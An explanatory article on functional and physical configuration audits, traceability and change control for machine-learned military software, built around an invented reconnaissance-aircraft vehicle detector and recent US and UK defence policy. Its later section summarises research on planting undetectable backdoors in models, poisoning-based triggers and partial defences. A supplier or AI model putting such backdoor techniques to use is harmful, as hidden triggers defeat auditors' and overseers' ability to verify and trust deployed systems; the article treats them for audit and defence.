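# Configuration audits and requirements traceability for machine-learned military software

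## What configuration audits check, and what training changes

Engineering organizations use configuration management to keep a product consistent with its requirements and documentation, from first design to retirement. Armed forces apply it to aircraft, radios and software, and they usually hold two audits before accepting a product. A functional configuration audit (FCA) checks that the product's actual performance meets its performance specification. A physical configuration audit (PCA) checks that the delivered product matches its design documentation. Engineers also record which part of the product fulfils each requirement, and a board reviews proposed changes. These practices developed around hardware and software that people write line by line. They are all harder to apply to machine-learned software, such as a program that picks out vehicles in aerial video, because its behavior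 comes from a numerical procedure run over example data.

In the United States, the usual source for definitions is the Department of Defense's *MIL-HDBK-61A*, a configuration management handbook from 2001. Revision B (Department of Defense, 2020) has since replaced it, according to the DSP Journal (2021), a Pentagon magazine on standardization. Anyone drafting contract language from the older definitions should therefore first check them against revision B, which is guidance only and may not be cited as a requirement. The main reference for the timing and content of reviews and audits is the Department of Defense's *Systems Engineering Guidebook* (2021).

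### Configuration items and baselines

The basic unit of this work is the configuration item, which the Department of Defense defines as any hardware, software or combination of both that satisfies an end-use function and that a program has designated for separate configuration management. An item can be any size, so both a ship and a round of ammunition can qualify. Program offices choose their items by judgment, with the help of a checklist of questions such as whether the item implements a critical capability, uses unproven technology or can be tested on its own. A single "yes" may be enough if it overrides the other answers. Software almost always qualifies, because it typically controls what the system does. Each new item requires its own reviews, audits, tests and paperwork, so the handbook's general advice is to have fewer items.

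A baseline is a configuration item's approved description, which people may change only through formal control. Programs keep three baselines. *Technical Reviews and Audits*, a reference page from DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, lists the review that normally sets each one. The Department of Defense guidebook lists the audit that later verifies it.

| Baseline | What it describes | Review that sets it | Audit that verifies it |
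|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | The performance of the whole system, and how to verify it | System Functional Review | System-level FCA |
| Allocated | The performance and interfaces that each configuration item must provide, and how to verify them | Preliminary Design Review | FCA of the item |
| Product | The detailed design; for software, the module designs that programmers code to | Critical Design Review (initial version) | PCA |

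The functional and allocated baselines specify the required results, and the product baseline specifies how the builder achieves them. The design work between them, in the words of the Department of Defense handbook, "essentially converts the performance requirements" into a definition specific enough to manufacture or, for software, to compile.

### The two audits

In an FCA, auditors look for evidence that the item meets each requirement in its specification. The Department of Defense guidebook accepts analysis, demonstration, examination and testing as verification methods, alone or combined. For a large system, the auditors may cover one functional area at a time and then hold a summary audit to deal with the open action items.

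The remedy for a shortfall depends on whether the requirement is in the baselined specification. Under the Department of Defense handbook, failure to meet a figure in that specification is an action item, which the contractor must correct without a change to the contract. If the item meets its specification but doesn't satisfy operators in the field, the remedy is usually a change proposal or a new contract provision. An FCA therefore certifies performance only against specified requirements.

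In a PCA, auditors compare the item "as built" with its technical documentation. For software, the Department of Defense guidebook calls for a detailed audit of design documentation, listings (the program text) and the documents that operators and maintainers will use. Auditors also confirm that any part redesigned after the FCA still meets its requirements. At system level, the PCA typically follows operational testing and precedes the decision on full-rate production. For software, a program may run the FCA and PCA at the same time, because the design that passes the FCA normally becomes the production design.

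Accurate documentation matters long after delivery because the people who support the item work from it. If the record is wrong, they buy the wrong spares or redesign the item from false information. The handbook lists unauthorized changes, cannibalized parts, overwork and unfinished paperwork among the causes of wrong records in service. Where appropriate, the Department of Defense allows the government to validate the contractor's verification process instead of inspecting the product itself.

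### Trace links and change control

A trace link is a recorded connection between a requirement and the artifact that implements or verifies it. Systems engineers collect these links in a requirements traceability matrix, and the Department of Defense expects them to work in both directions. Engineers trace downward to find "childless parents", high-level requirements that no part of the design addresses, and upward to find "orphans", low-level requirements that no longer trace to any higher-level requirement. They can also use the matrix to see what else a proposed change will affect.

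An engineering change proposal (ECP) describes and justifies a proposed change to a baseline. A configuration control board (CCB) of technical and administrative representatives reviews the proposal and recommends approval or disapproval. In practice, the program manager usually approves changes through this board. Each ECP is either Class I or Class II, and the program's configuration management plan defines the boundary between them. A government CCB must approve or disapprove every Class I change. For a Class II change, the government's representative normally only agrees that the contractor has classified it correctly. *Tailoring of EIA-649-1*, a supplement to the industry standard for defense contracts, uses "Major" as the equivalent of Class I.

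After the board approves a proposal, the contractor still needs a contract modification or an equivalent order before starting work. The Department of Defense handbook gives typical deadlines of 30 days for an urgent proposal and 48 hours for the technical decision on an emergency proposal.

### One conventional function, from requirement to audit

An invented example shows what these steps rely on when people write the software. The system specification for a small battery-powered reconnaissance aircraft requires the aircraft to warn its operator when the remaining energy falls below the energy needed to fly home plus a 20% reserve. This requirement belongs to the functional baseline. The allocated baseline divides the job between the flight software, which must calculate the threshold and raise the warning within two seconds, and the ground station, which must display it.

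A software engineer then writes the design, which calculates the energy needed to fly home as the average power draw multiplied by the distance and divided by the ground speed. The software raises the warning when the remaining energy drops below 1.2 times that figure. Suppose the aircraft is 12 km from home, flies at 60 km/h and draws 400 watts. The trip takes 0.2 hours and uses 80 watt-hours, so the threshold is 96 watt-hours. A programmer turns the design into a few lines of code, and a reviewer can compare them with the design description and see that the formula and the factor of 1.2 match.

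The tester also uses the design, which contains a single threshold, so the informative tests are on either side of it. With the simulated aircraft at 12 km, the tester sets the battery to 97 watt-hours and expects no warning, then sets it to 95 and expects one. The tester repeats this pair of tests at other distances and in a headwind. At the FCA, the auditors follow the trace link from the requirement to the test report and find that every test passed.

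Ten or twenty tests cannot cover every distance, wind and battery level, but the auditors accept them because the design shows that one formula governs all the cases. The tests establish that the code carries out the formula, so the result also applies to flights that nobody simulated.

At the PCA, the auditors examine the as-built records, including the Software Product Specification. According to the Department of Defense handbook, this specification contains or references the executable program, the source files, the "as-built" design information and the procedures for compiling and modifying the software. If an auditor finds 1.1 in the source file where the design has 1.2, that is a discrepancy, and the auditor can calculate without a flight that the warning at 12 km will come at 88 watt-hours instead of 96.

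Change control also depends on this readability. After some cold-weather flights, the operators ask for a 25% reserve. The ECP identifies the requirement, and the trace links lead to one paragraph of design, one constant in the code and a known set of tests. At 12 km the new threshold is 100 watt-hours, so the test at 97 watt-hours, which used to pass only if there was no warning, must now pass only if there is one. The board can see everything the change affects before it votes.

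### A second function on the same aircraft

The same aircraft carries a camera and a detector, a program that flags vehicles in the video for an operator to look at. Like the battery warning, the detector and its figures are invented. The requirement is that the detector shall find at least 90% of vehicles, demonstrated with 90% confidence, in each of 12 operating conditions. These conditions are the combinations of three terrains (open, wooded and built-up), day or night, and summer or winter.

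"Shown with 90% confidence" means the test must be strict enough that a detector whose true rate is below 90% would pass no more than one time in ten. "In each" means the detector must meet the requirement in every condition. A detector that finds 95% of vehicles in eleven conditions but only 50% in wooded terrain on winter nights fails, even though its average is 91.25% if every condition counts equally.

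Developers train a model for this function because no engineer can write its rule the way the battery engineer wrote the formula. The input is a grid of pixel values, and nobody knows how to specify in a design document which patterns show a truck under a tree and which show a shadow.

The developers begin by choosing an architecture, a fixed arrangement of arithmetic in which each layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the results to the next layer. The weights start out mostly random. The developers also assemble data, in this case images in which people have marked the vehicles, and choose a loss, a formula that measures how far the model's output is from the marked answer. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss.

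A toy model with two weights, w₁ and w₂, can show one adjustment. It takes two measurements from an image patch, x₁ and x₂, and computes a score s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. It then converts the score into a probability that the patch shows a vehicle, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). For a patch that a person has labeled "vehicle", a common loss is −ln p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows as p falls.

Suppose the measurements are 2 and 1, and the starting weights are 0.10 and −0.40. The score is −0.20, the probability p is 0.45 and the loss is 0.80. Calculus gives the direction in which to move each weight. For this loss and this label, the developer's program adds to each weight the step size times (1 − p) times the matching input. With a step size of 0.1, the first weight rises by 0.11 to 0.21, and the second by 0.055 to −0.345. The score for the same patch is now 0.075, the probability that it is a vehicle has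 risen to 0.52, and the loss has fallen to 0.66.

A practical detector has millions of weights, and its developers repeat the adjustment over a very large set of images. Two training runs on the same data usually end with different weights, because the starting weights are random and the program usually shuffles the images. The developers freeze the weights when the loss stops improving on images held back from training. Aboard the aircraft, the frozen model only processes new images, which is called inference.

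This procedure does not use the requirement. The loss does not include the 90% figure, and it is calculated the same way for wooded terrain on winter nights as for any other condition. If the developers collected few images of that kind, the detector can reach a low average loss and still perform badly in those conditions.

### The design that is missing

Conventional audits rely on a readable design that links the requirement to the behavior, such as the formula for the battery warning. The detector's architecture definition, training program, data records and video-input code are also readable, and auditors should review them all, but none contains the rule by which the detector tells a truck from a shadow. That rule is in the weights, which are hard to read as a design. An auditor who found 1.1 in place of 1.2 in the battery code could calculate the consequence, but one who learns that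 a weight is 0.29 instead of 0.31 has to run the model to find out whether anything changed.

Training weakens each of these practices in a different way. At the FCA, test results are still evidence about the kinds of images tested, but if the tests contained only full daylight and full darkness, no formula extends the results to a snow-covered truck at dusk. At the PCA, auditors can establish that the delivered file is the one on record, but they have no design description to compare its contents with. A trace link from the requirement for wooded terrain on winter nights leads to the weights as a whole, as do the links from the other eleven conditions. If a board considers retraining the detector to improve its night performance, the change may alter every weight, and no paragraph or constant marks where the effects stop.

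A skeptic could object that much conventional software is also too large for anyone to read in full, and that governments often buy it without looking inside. The objection has some merit. Under the acquisition policy described in the Department of Defense handbook, the government buys to performance specifications unless it needs an identical item, and it may leave the detailed design to the contractor. In that case, the government's own acceptance already relies on measured performance. But the handbook still calls for the contractor to audit both performance and design on every configuration item in the product, especially where the government plans no audit of its own, and it describes an internal PCA as essential when the government does not plan to control the design. These instructions presuppose that the contractor's engineers can read what they built. With a trained detector, the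 engineers can read the architecture and the training program, but they can read the weights no better than the government can.

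## Which military rules apply and who does the auditing

If neither the contractor nor the government can read the detector's rule in its weights, auditors have to rely more on test results and on records of how the developers trained the model. US defense policy on these matters is recent. One manual sets test procedures that bind Pentagon organizations, two guidebooks give advice, and a January 2026 strategy lets officials waive many requirements to move faster. These texts address testers and program managers, so a configuration auditor has to work out which parts apply.

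### The manual for operational testing

The most specific binding text is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on December 9, 2024. It covers operational testing, which checks whether a system works for its users in realistic conditions, and live-fire testing, which examines survivability and lethality. The military departments and other Pentagon organizations must follow it, while contractors must comply only as far as their contracts require.

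The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model, such as the vehicle detector, learns from examples that people have labeled. It excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for the results of its actions, and generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The department planned to cover these once test procedures for them had matured.

An auditor should check the manual's current status on the Pentagon's Directives Division website before citing it. Under the January 2026 strategy, the Chief Digital and AI Office, which leads the department's AI policy, must bring all existing AI guidance into line with it, so a text from 2024 may have changed or lapsed.

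The manual's most useful contribution to an FCA is its division of data into four sets.

| Dataset | Purpose | Source of the cases | Do developers have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | To set the weights | Real data, synthetic data or both | Yes |
| Validation | To check learning and tune the settings of the training procedure | The same population as the training data | Yes |
| Test | To measure the trained model's capabilities and limitations | Possibly the same population again | Yes, they share it with testers |
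| Independent test | To judge operational performance | Operationally representative cases, including unfamiliar conditions and erroneous inputs | No |

When a contractor reports that a detector found 95% of vehicles "on the test set", the figure may well come from data the developers already had, so the auditor needs to ask who held the data. The manual's wording can cause confusion because its definitions have developers and testers share the test dataset, but a later paragraph tells test organizations to withhold "the test datasets" for independent testing, which makes sense only for the independent test set.

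The independent test set must not share any instance with the other three sets. Video split by frame meets this rule because each frame is a separate instance, but neighboring frames show almost the same scene. At the example aircraft's speed of 60 km/h, a camera that takes 30 frames a second records a new frame every 56 centimeters. If one of two neighboring frames is in the training set and the other is in the independent test set, the detector may only be recognizing a truck it has already seen. An auditor should therefore ask whether the testers separated the data by flight or only by frame.

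The operational test agency, a service's independent testing organization, and a "trusted agent" identify the test data. The program manager appoints the trusted agent to help build and maintain that data, and must also give the testers access to the training data and the model's technical specifications. When the program drafts its contracts, the testers advise on access to the contractor's configuration management network, datasets, model architectures, trained weights and training settings. This advice also matters for a physical configuration audit (PCA), because a government that bought only a working detector may have no right to inspect the records behind it.

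Testing continues after fielding. The Department of Defense requires the program manager to set the criteria for new operational tests, and the test strategy must include a plan for detecting changes in the design or environment that may require them. Test plans must also explain when and how often the developers train the model, which tests follow each round of training, and how the program tracks versions of the data and the model. The manual does not specify the criteria for new tests, so for the example detector, a program manager might order them after any retraining, after a camera replacement, or before a deployment to a desert.

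The testers should also enlarge the independent test set over time. A detector that scored 93% one year and 91% the next may not have become worse, because the later set may contain harder cases. The auditor needs to know the versions of both the test set and the model.

The manual is weaker on trace links. It lists mapping a model's capabilities to operational and system requirements only as something that testing "may include". An auditor who wants a trace link for each of the detector's 12 operating conditions has to find that obligation in the contract or the configuration management plan.

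### Advice from the two guidebooks

Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still building a system, and its results guide the design. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) advises government teams that do this testing.

The guidebook lists rapid configuration changes among the reasons evaluators struggle to generalize from particular tests. It advises programs to keep test teams and equipment after fielding, though they might disband them for a conventional system. A deliberate change to the model may require new datasets and performance measures, and another round of verification, validation and accreditation. In that round, evaluators check that the model and its data are correct and suit the mission, and an official approves them for a specific use. The same official has to judge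 which revised models need revalidation.

The guidebook bases the duty to accredit trained models on DoD Instruction 5000.61, a modeling and simulation policy. That reading is open to dispute, because the instruction covers "models, simulations" and associated data, and the guidebook itself warns that "model" means something different in machine learning than in simulation. A program that wants accreditation for every retrained detector would be safer writing that requirement into the contract than relying on the instruction alone.

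In the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, "traceable" means that the relevant personnel understand the technology and that its methods, data sources and design documentation are open to audit. A program can satisfy this principle with thorough documentation and still have no trace links from its requirements. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends two documents that help with both the principle and requirements tracing. A data card describes where a dataset came from, how the developers processed it and what its known limits are. A model card describes a model's intended uses and known shortcomings, and can help trace performance from requirements to output. For systems within its scope, the 2024 manual requires the test strategy to include both cards.

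A good data card for the vehicle detector might show that only 2% of the training images came from wooded terrain on winter nights. An FCA auditor would then know to check those conditions first, but not whether the detector meets its 90% requirement in them.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), published in September, covers systems that act physically and independently. It excludes aids to human decisions that do not physically act. It therefore does not cover a detector that only flags vehicles for an operator, but it would cover the aircraft if the detector's output steered the flight. The guidebook has sections on assurance cases, testing after acceptance and task-based certification. It also warns that opaque AI components leave performance unknown in untested scenarios.

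### What binds, and what neither audit gets

Both guidebooks are advisory, and the one on autonomous systems says it "is not a directive". The manual and DoD Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons bind the Pentagon organizations within their scope. The directive requires one review before formal development and another before fielding. At the second review, the program must show that it can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behavior. The February guidebook advises planners to consider whether changes after fielding require new certification under the directive.

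None of this amounts to an FCA or PCA for trained models. The manual's procedures do not name either audit, and neither guidebook's table of contents lists a section on them. The contract and the program's configuration management plan still require the audits. Program offices and contractors can take some of their evidence from the newer texts, but they have to design the audits themselves. The manual is a sound guide for the independent test set in the detector's FCA. It also supports access to the weights and version records for the PCA, but it has no procedure for confirming that the delivered file is the one the testers examined.

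### Airworthiness and the British directive

The aircraft that carries the detector also needs airworthiness certification. The Department of Defense guidebook on AI-enabled systems lists several ways machine learning complicates this certification. Certifiers need to verify that the program has dealt with any safety hazard caused by gaps in the training data. They also need to know the worst errors the model can make, its average performance, and whether it is brittle, meaning that a tiny change in the input can sharply change its output. If the designers add runtime assurance, in which a monitor switches to a simpler backup when the model looks unreliable, certifiers must also consider the monitor, the backup and the switching.

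How much this matters depends on what the model controls. If the example detector misses a truck, the operator loses information but the aircraft keeps flying safely, whereas a miss could destroy the aircraft if the same detector is choosing a landing site. The guidebook lists what certifiers should examine but sets no pass marks. Programs that want a more detailed process may look to the standards now emerging in civil aviation.

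The United Kingdom's Ministry of Defence published Part 1 of *JSP 936*, its directive on dependable AI in defence, in November 2024. Part 1 of a JSP is mandatory for defence organizations, and Part 2 is guidance. The directive has a wider scope than the American test manual because it covers development and use as well as testing. It also makes designated Responsible AI Senior Officers accountable within their organizations. A British auditor can therefore cite one mandatory text across a model's life and has a named official to approach. A separate British standard, Def Stan 05-057, contains the rules for configuration management, so the auditor still has to connect the two.

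### The case for speed

In January 2026 the Department of War, a name the Department of Defense has also used since September 2025, issued an AI strategy that changes who can waive test requirements (Department of War, 2026). The strategy creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and can waive requirements not set by statute. It also lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers".

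The strategy does not mention configuration audits or specify which parts of the 2024 manual the board can waive. The manual cites several sections of federal law as authority. The board cannot waive those laws, but it could probably waive procedures that exist only in the manual, such as the detailed rules on the four datasets. An auditor who finds that a program skipped one of these procedures should ask for the written waiver and keep it with the audit record.

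The strategy also orders the Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange deliveries from vendors so that the military can deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release. This rule covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models that AI companies sell, not a detector trained for one aircraft. Conventional change control could use up the whole period, because a board typically takes 30 days for an urgent ECP, which would leave no time to install the new version.

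Most of these frontier models are generative, so they also fall outside the scope of the 2024 manual. The February 2025 guidebook describes generative AI testing as a discipline "still in its infancy", so the models with the shortest deadline have the least developed test procedures.

Secretary Pete Hegseth begins his case for the strategy by claiming that military AI is a race in which "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He argues that models improve so quickly that a force using versions a few months old gives up an advantage, and that small teams can give operators software, get feedback within days and fix problems. In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he describes obstacles in areas such as testing and contracting as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

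This argument is strong for configuration control. Suppose a retrained detector finds 94% of vehicles at night and the fielded one finds 85%. For each month a board spends considering the change, crews flying at night miss 15 of every 100 vehicles instead of six. Audit reports don't normally include those misses. But the calculation is right only if someone has measured the 94% properly, and the critics doubt that the Pentagon can do this at the pace it has set.

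### The shortage of evaluators

Critics writing in War on the Rocks, a defense commentary site, accept that many of the barriers should have been removed sooner. The security authorization for a single system can take 12 to 18 months, which is far too slow for models that change every few weeks or months. But they object that a waiver does not supply the engineers, data and computing power needed to evaluate the systems the military deploys. They also argue that rushed evaluation will slow adoption, because operators learn to distrust and bypass a model when nobody has identified how it fails.

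The critics' example, the Pentagon's Maven targeting system, is similar to the vehicle detector. In 2024 evaluations by the 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Those were still the most recent public figures when the critics wrote in 2026. Maven may have improved a great deal since the evaluations, but nobody outside the program can check.

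The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which issued the 2024 manual, has the strongest claim to independence, but Hegseth cut its staff by roughly half in May 2025. According to War on the Rocks, the office has since dropped nearly 100 programs from its oversight list. The manual gives the director the power to approve deviations from its procedures for systems on that list, so a program that leaves the list also loses this outside check.

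One part of the Pentagon now holds much of the remaining authority. An August 2025 order moved the Chief Digital and AI Office under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, which analysts in the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* describe as "an effective demotion". The same under secretary runs the Barrier Removal Board and oversees the office that wrote both guidebooks. The order's stated aim was to unify AI strategy and speed up delivery, and a single chain of command may do that. It also means that the same official is responsible for much of the testing advice and can waive test requirements.

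A shared evaluation system could ease the shortage. Peck reported in *Military Times* that the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, was seeking an evaluation "harness" and that proposals were due on March 24, 2026. The harness would test any contractor's model against mission-specific benchmarks as new versions appeared. It would also simulate degraded networks, run automated attacks and compare how people, AI and the two together performed. This would be useful at an FCA because auditors could run the same tests on each version and compare the scores. But the announcement only asked for proposals, and the critics say the department still depends on its vendors' benchmarks.

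The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the staffing problem in a report of October 14, 2026. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the office in charge of the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its 10 authorized positions as of February. A working council that the office set up to share solutions across the department stopped meeting in late 2024 and resumed in August 2025, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. The GAO recommended formally chartering the council and addressing the vacancies, and the department agreed to both. The office's staff do not normally conduct functional or physical configuration audits (FCAs or PCAs), but program offices look to them for help applying the department's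 AI policies.

The GAO also surveyed officials on 10 of the department's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the 10 officials reported requirements that did not align with the department's responsible AI tenets. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, noted that the tenets come from a memo, not a department instruction. Three officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. The sample was small, and some of the projects were at an early stage. However, the test strategy for any project within the scope of the 2024 manual must include a monitoring plan, which an auditor can ask to see.

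## What trained weights reveal when inspected

An auditor who opens the vehicle detector's weights file can confirm the number of layers, their sizes and the range of the stored values, but can't tell from them what rule the detector uses to identify vehicles. The number of weights explains only part of this difficulty, some of which appears even in a network with two units.

### A network small enough to read

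A unit is one of the sums that a layer computes, together with the nonlinear step that follows it. The most common step, which engineers call a rectified linear unit or ReLU, replaces negative values with zero, so it turns a sum z into max(0, z). The following network has one input, x, and two such units:

f(x) = 3·max(0, 2x) − max(0, x − 1)

The network's file holds six numbers: an incoming weight, an offset and an outgoing weight for each of two units. These are 2, 0 and 3 for the first unit and 1, −1 and −1 for the second. At x = 2, the first unit contributes 3 × (2 × 2 + 0) = 12 and the second contributes −1 × (1 × 2 − 1) = −1, so the output is 11.

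An engineer can rewrite this file without affecting any output. The network adds up the units' contributions, so the engineer can store the second unit first. The engineer can also double a unit's incoming weight and offset and halve its outgoing weight, because 1.5·max(0, 4x) always equals 3·max(0, 2x).

| Version | Stored numbers | Output at x = 0.5 | Output at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 0, 3, 1, −1, −1 | 3 | 11 |
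| Units swapped | 1, −1, −1, 2, 0, 3 | 3 | 11 |
| First unit rescaled | 4, 0, 1.5, 1, −1, −1 | 3 | 11 |
| One weight altered | 2, 0, 3.1, 1, −1, −1 | 3.1 | 11.4 |

The swap changes all six stored numbers but none of the outputs, while the alteration in the last row changes one number and every output for positive x. An auditor therefore can't judge a difference in behavior by counting how many numbers differ. A layer of only 10 units has 3,628,800 possible orders. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* that random training is just as likely to arrive at one order as another. Auditors who compare two training runs number by number may therefore be comparing unrelated units.

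Design documentation explains the purpose of each part of a conventional program, so a reviewer can still match up the parts after a programmer reorders functions or renames variables without changing what the program does. Weights come with no such explanation. In aviation, *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) found that engineers cannot relate a model's learned parameters to its requirements, so the usual trace links are missing.

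With two units, an auditor can work out the missing description by hand. Below x = 0, both units are off and the output is 0. Between 0 and 1, only the first unit is on and the output is 6x. Above 1, both are on and the output is 5x + 1. If a supplier added a third unit, −100·max(0, x − 50), every test with x up to 50 would still pass, but at x = 60 the output would be −699 instead of 301. The auditor would notice the −100 and the −50 immediately because the file would contain only nine numbers.

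This way of reading soon becomes impractical. Each unit is either on or off, so n units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations, which is more than a billion for 30 units.

### Features spread across units

Trained networks often use distributed representations, in which one unit helps to represent many features and each feature depends on several units. An auditor of such a network can't simply label one unit for windshields and another for shadows, and has to examine units in combination.

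In a simplified layer of three units, a windshield in the image might activate units 1 and 2, a wet roof units 1 and 3, and the edge of a shadow units 2 and 3. No single unit stands for any of the three features. Unit 1 is active for both a windshield and a wet roof, and only the other active unit tells them apart. A layer of 100 units has 4,950 possible pairs. If each feature uses one pair, the layer can represent far more features than it has units, provided that only a few occur together.

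This also makes repairs risky. Suppose the detector mistakes wet roofs for vehicles, and an engineer weakens unit 1 to stop it. The detector also gets worse at recognizing windshields.

### Equal test scores, different models

Even if auditors could fully interpret one detector, their findings might not apply to another that the same developers trained in the same way. The contractor may regard detectors from two training runs as interchangeable if both find 94% of vehicles on the test set.

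D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. The developer gets one of these models by chance. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, they tested whether these models are equivalent.

The team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large public collection of labeled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the other random choices. The team also further trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier, from one shared starting point, again varying only the random choices. It tested the copies on standard ImageNet images, on versions of those images artificially corrupted at the highest intensity,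 and on ObjectNet, a collection of familiar objects in varied settings. The table gives the copies' average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation between copies in parentheses.

| Test images | ResNet-50, 50 copies | BiT, 30 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
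| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

Average accuracy fell under all the harder conditions, which is a familiar problem. The new finding was how much the copies differed from one another. The ResNet-50 copies had almost the same accuracy on standard images, but their accuracy varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images. A developer could not have picked the better copies in advance, because accuracy on standard images correlated little with accuracy on corrupted ones. Pairs of ResNet-50 copies also gave different answers on 51% of ObjectNet images, compared with 24.5% of standard images showing the same kinds of object.

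A second experiment by D'Amour and colleagues is closer to the aircraft's situation because it involved a change of camera. The team trained 10 models to find diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, differing only in the random start of their final training. Accuracy varied more between the models on a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set, and the smaller sample for the new camera was unlikely to explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two of the models were nearly identical in how well predicted risk matched actual disease on the four familiar camera types, but clearly differed on the fifth.

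These models are now old, and the corruptions were extreme. Changes in brightness also separated the copies much less than pixelation did. But changing the seed covers only a few of the models a pipeline could return, so the true range may be wider. Later evidence also shows ordinary training producing behavior that nobody asked for. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research program, describes clean models that had learned false shortcuts, such as always associating cows with grass.

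In an FCA, a test result therefore applies only to the weights file tested, and the auditors should not extend it to the training recipe. They can also ask the contractor to train five detectors with different seeds and report the results for each of the 12 operating conditions. If all five find about 94% of vehicles overall but range from 74% to 91% in wooded terrain on winter nights, the training data do not determine how a detector behaves in those conditions. The testers would then have good reason to add more such cases to the independent test set.

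### Hidden behavior that inspection cannot feasibly find

Besides random variation, auditors may face deliberate deception by a dishonest supplier. A backdoor, or trojan, is behavior that someone plants in a model and that appears only when the input meets a secret condition, called the trigger. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions and for two kinds of inspector, that a supplier could plant a backdoor that the customer has no feasible way to detect.

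One kind of inspector can run the model on chosen inputs but cannot look inside it. For this inspector, the proof covers any model and assumes that digital signatures are secure, as much of computer security already does. Without the supplier's secret key, no efficient method can find even one input on which the tampered model and the original differ, so the tampered model will score as well as the original on an independent test set.

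The other kind of inspector has the architecture, the weights and the training data. For this inspector, the proof covers only certain models with randomly chosen features, including ReLU networks with a single hidden layer, and it assumes that no efficient program can solve certain mathematical problems. The supplier runs the prescribed training method on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random choices. Even so, no efficient program can do meaningfully better than guess whether the model has been tampered with.

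The proof for an inspector who can read the weights rules out any general claim that a careful enough reading must find tampering. An auditor therefore should not sign a statement that a supplier's model "contains no hidden behavior", however long the inspection took. The proof doesn't extend to the deep networks in a working vehicle detector, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether other popular training methods also allow tampering to be hidden this way.

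*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that backdoors are harder to hide when an attacker can influence a model only through the labels on some of its training examples. Such an attacker has to teach the model the secret rule from examples. A defender who has the weights and as many labeled examples of the trigger as the attacker used can learn any rule the model can, and the attacker can't use this method to plant a rule that is too hard to learn from examples. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, no setting produced a backdoor that both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

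Kaneko's result is useful mainly when the government or a trusted contractor controls the training run and an outside firm supplies only the labels. It concerns reconstructing the trigger rule, not discovering that a backdoor exists. The defender also needs examples of the trigger, which an auditor with no reason for suspicion is unlikely to have.

As another defense, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply the random values used in training and require the supplier to prove that it ran the agreed training program with them. The proof would take considerably more work than the training, and it doesn't help a customer who also relies on the supplier's expertise to design the training. Further training by the customer may not help either, since the backdoors in Goldwasser and colleagues' first proof can survive it. A follow-up paper, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*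 (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024), showed that a customer can sometimes weaken or remove a backdoor without detecting it. The method depends on mathematical properties of the correct answers, so an auditor can't assume that it works for images of vehicles.

### Proofs about small networks

Formal verification offers auditors much stronger evidence if the network is small and the requirement is precise. It aims to prove that a property holds for every input in a stated range, without testing each one. For the two-unit network, this can be done by hand, even though the range from x = 0 to x = 2 contains infinitely many inputs. The output rises from 0 to 6 between x = 0 and x = 1, and from 6 to 11 between x = 1 and x = 2, so no input in the range can produce an output above 11.

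For larger networks, engineers use a solver, a program that searches for an input that would break the property. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the property holds. The obstacle is again the number of on-off combinations of the units. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that standard methods easily handle everything in a network except the units' nonlinear on-off steps, which quickly cause an exponential increase in the number of cases.

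*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that postpones splitting a unit into its two cases, which often makes the split unnecessary. Researchers used it to verify safety properties of networks for a prototype of ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision avoidance system. These networks were about ten times larger than the largest that earlier methods could handle. They were also well suited to proof because their inputs are a few physical quantities, such as the distance to the other aircraft, so an engineer can write requirements directly in those terms.

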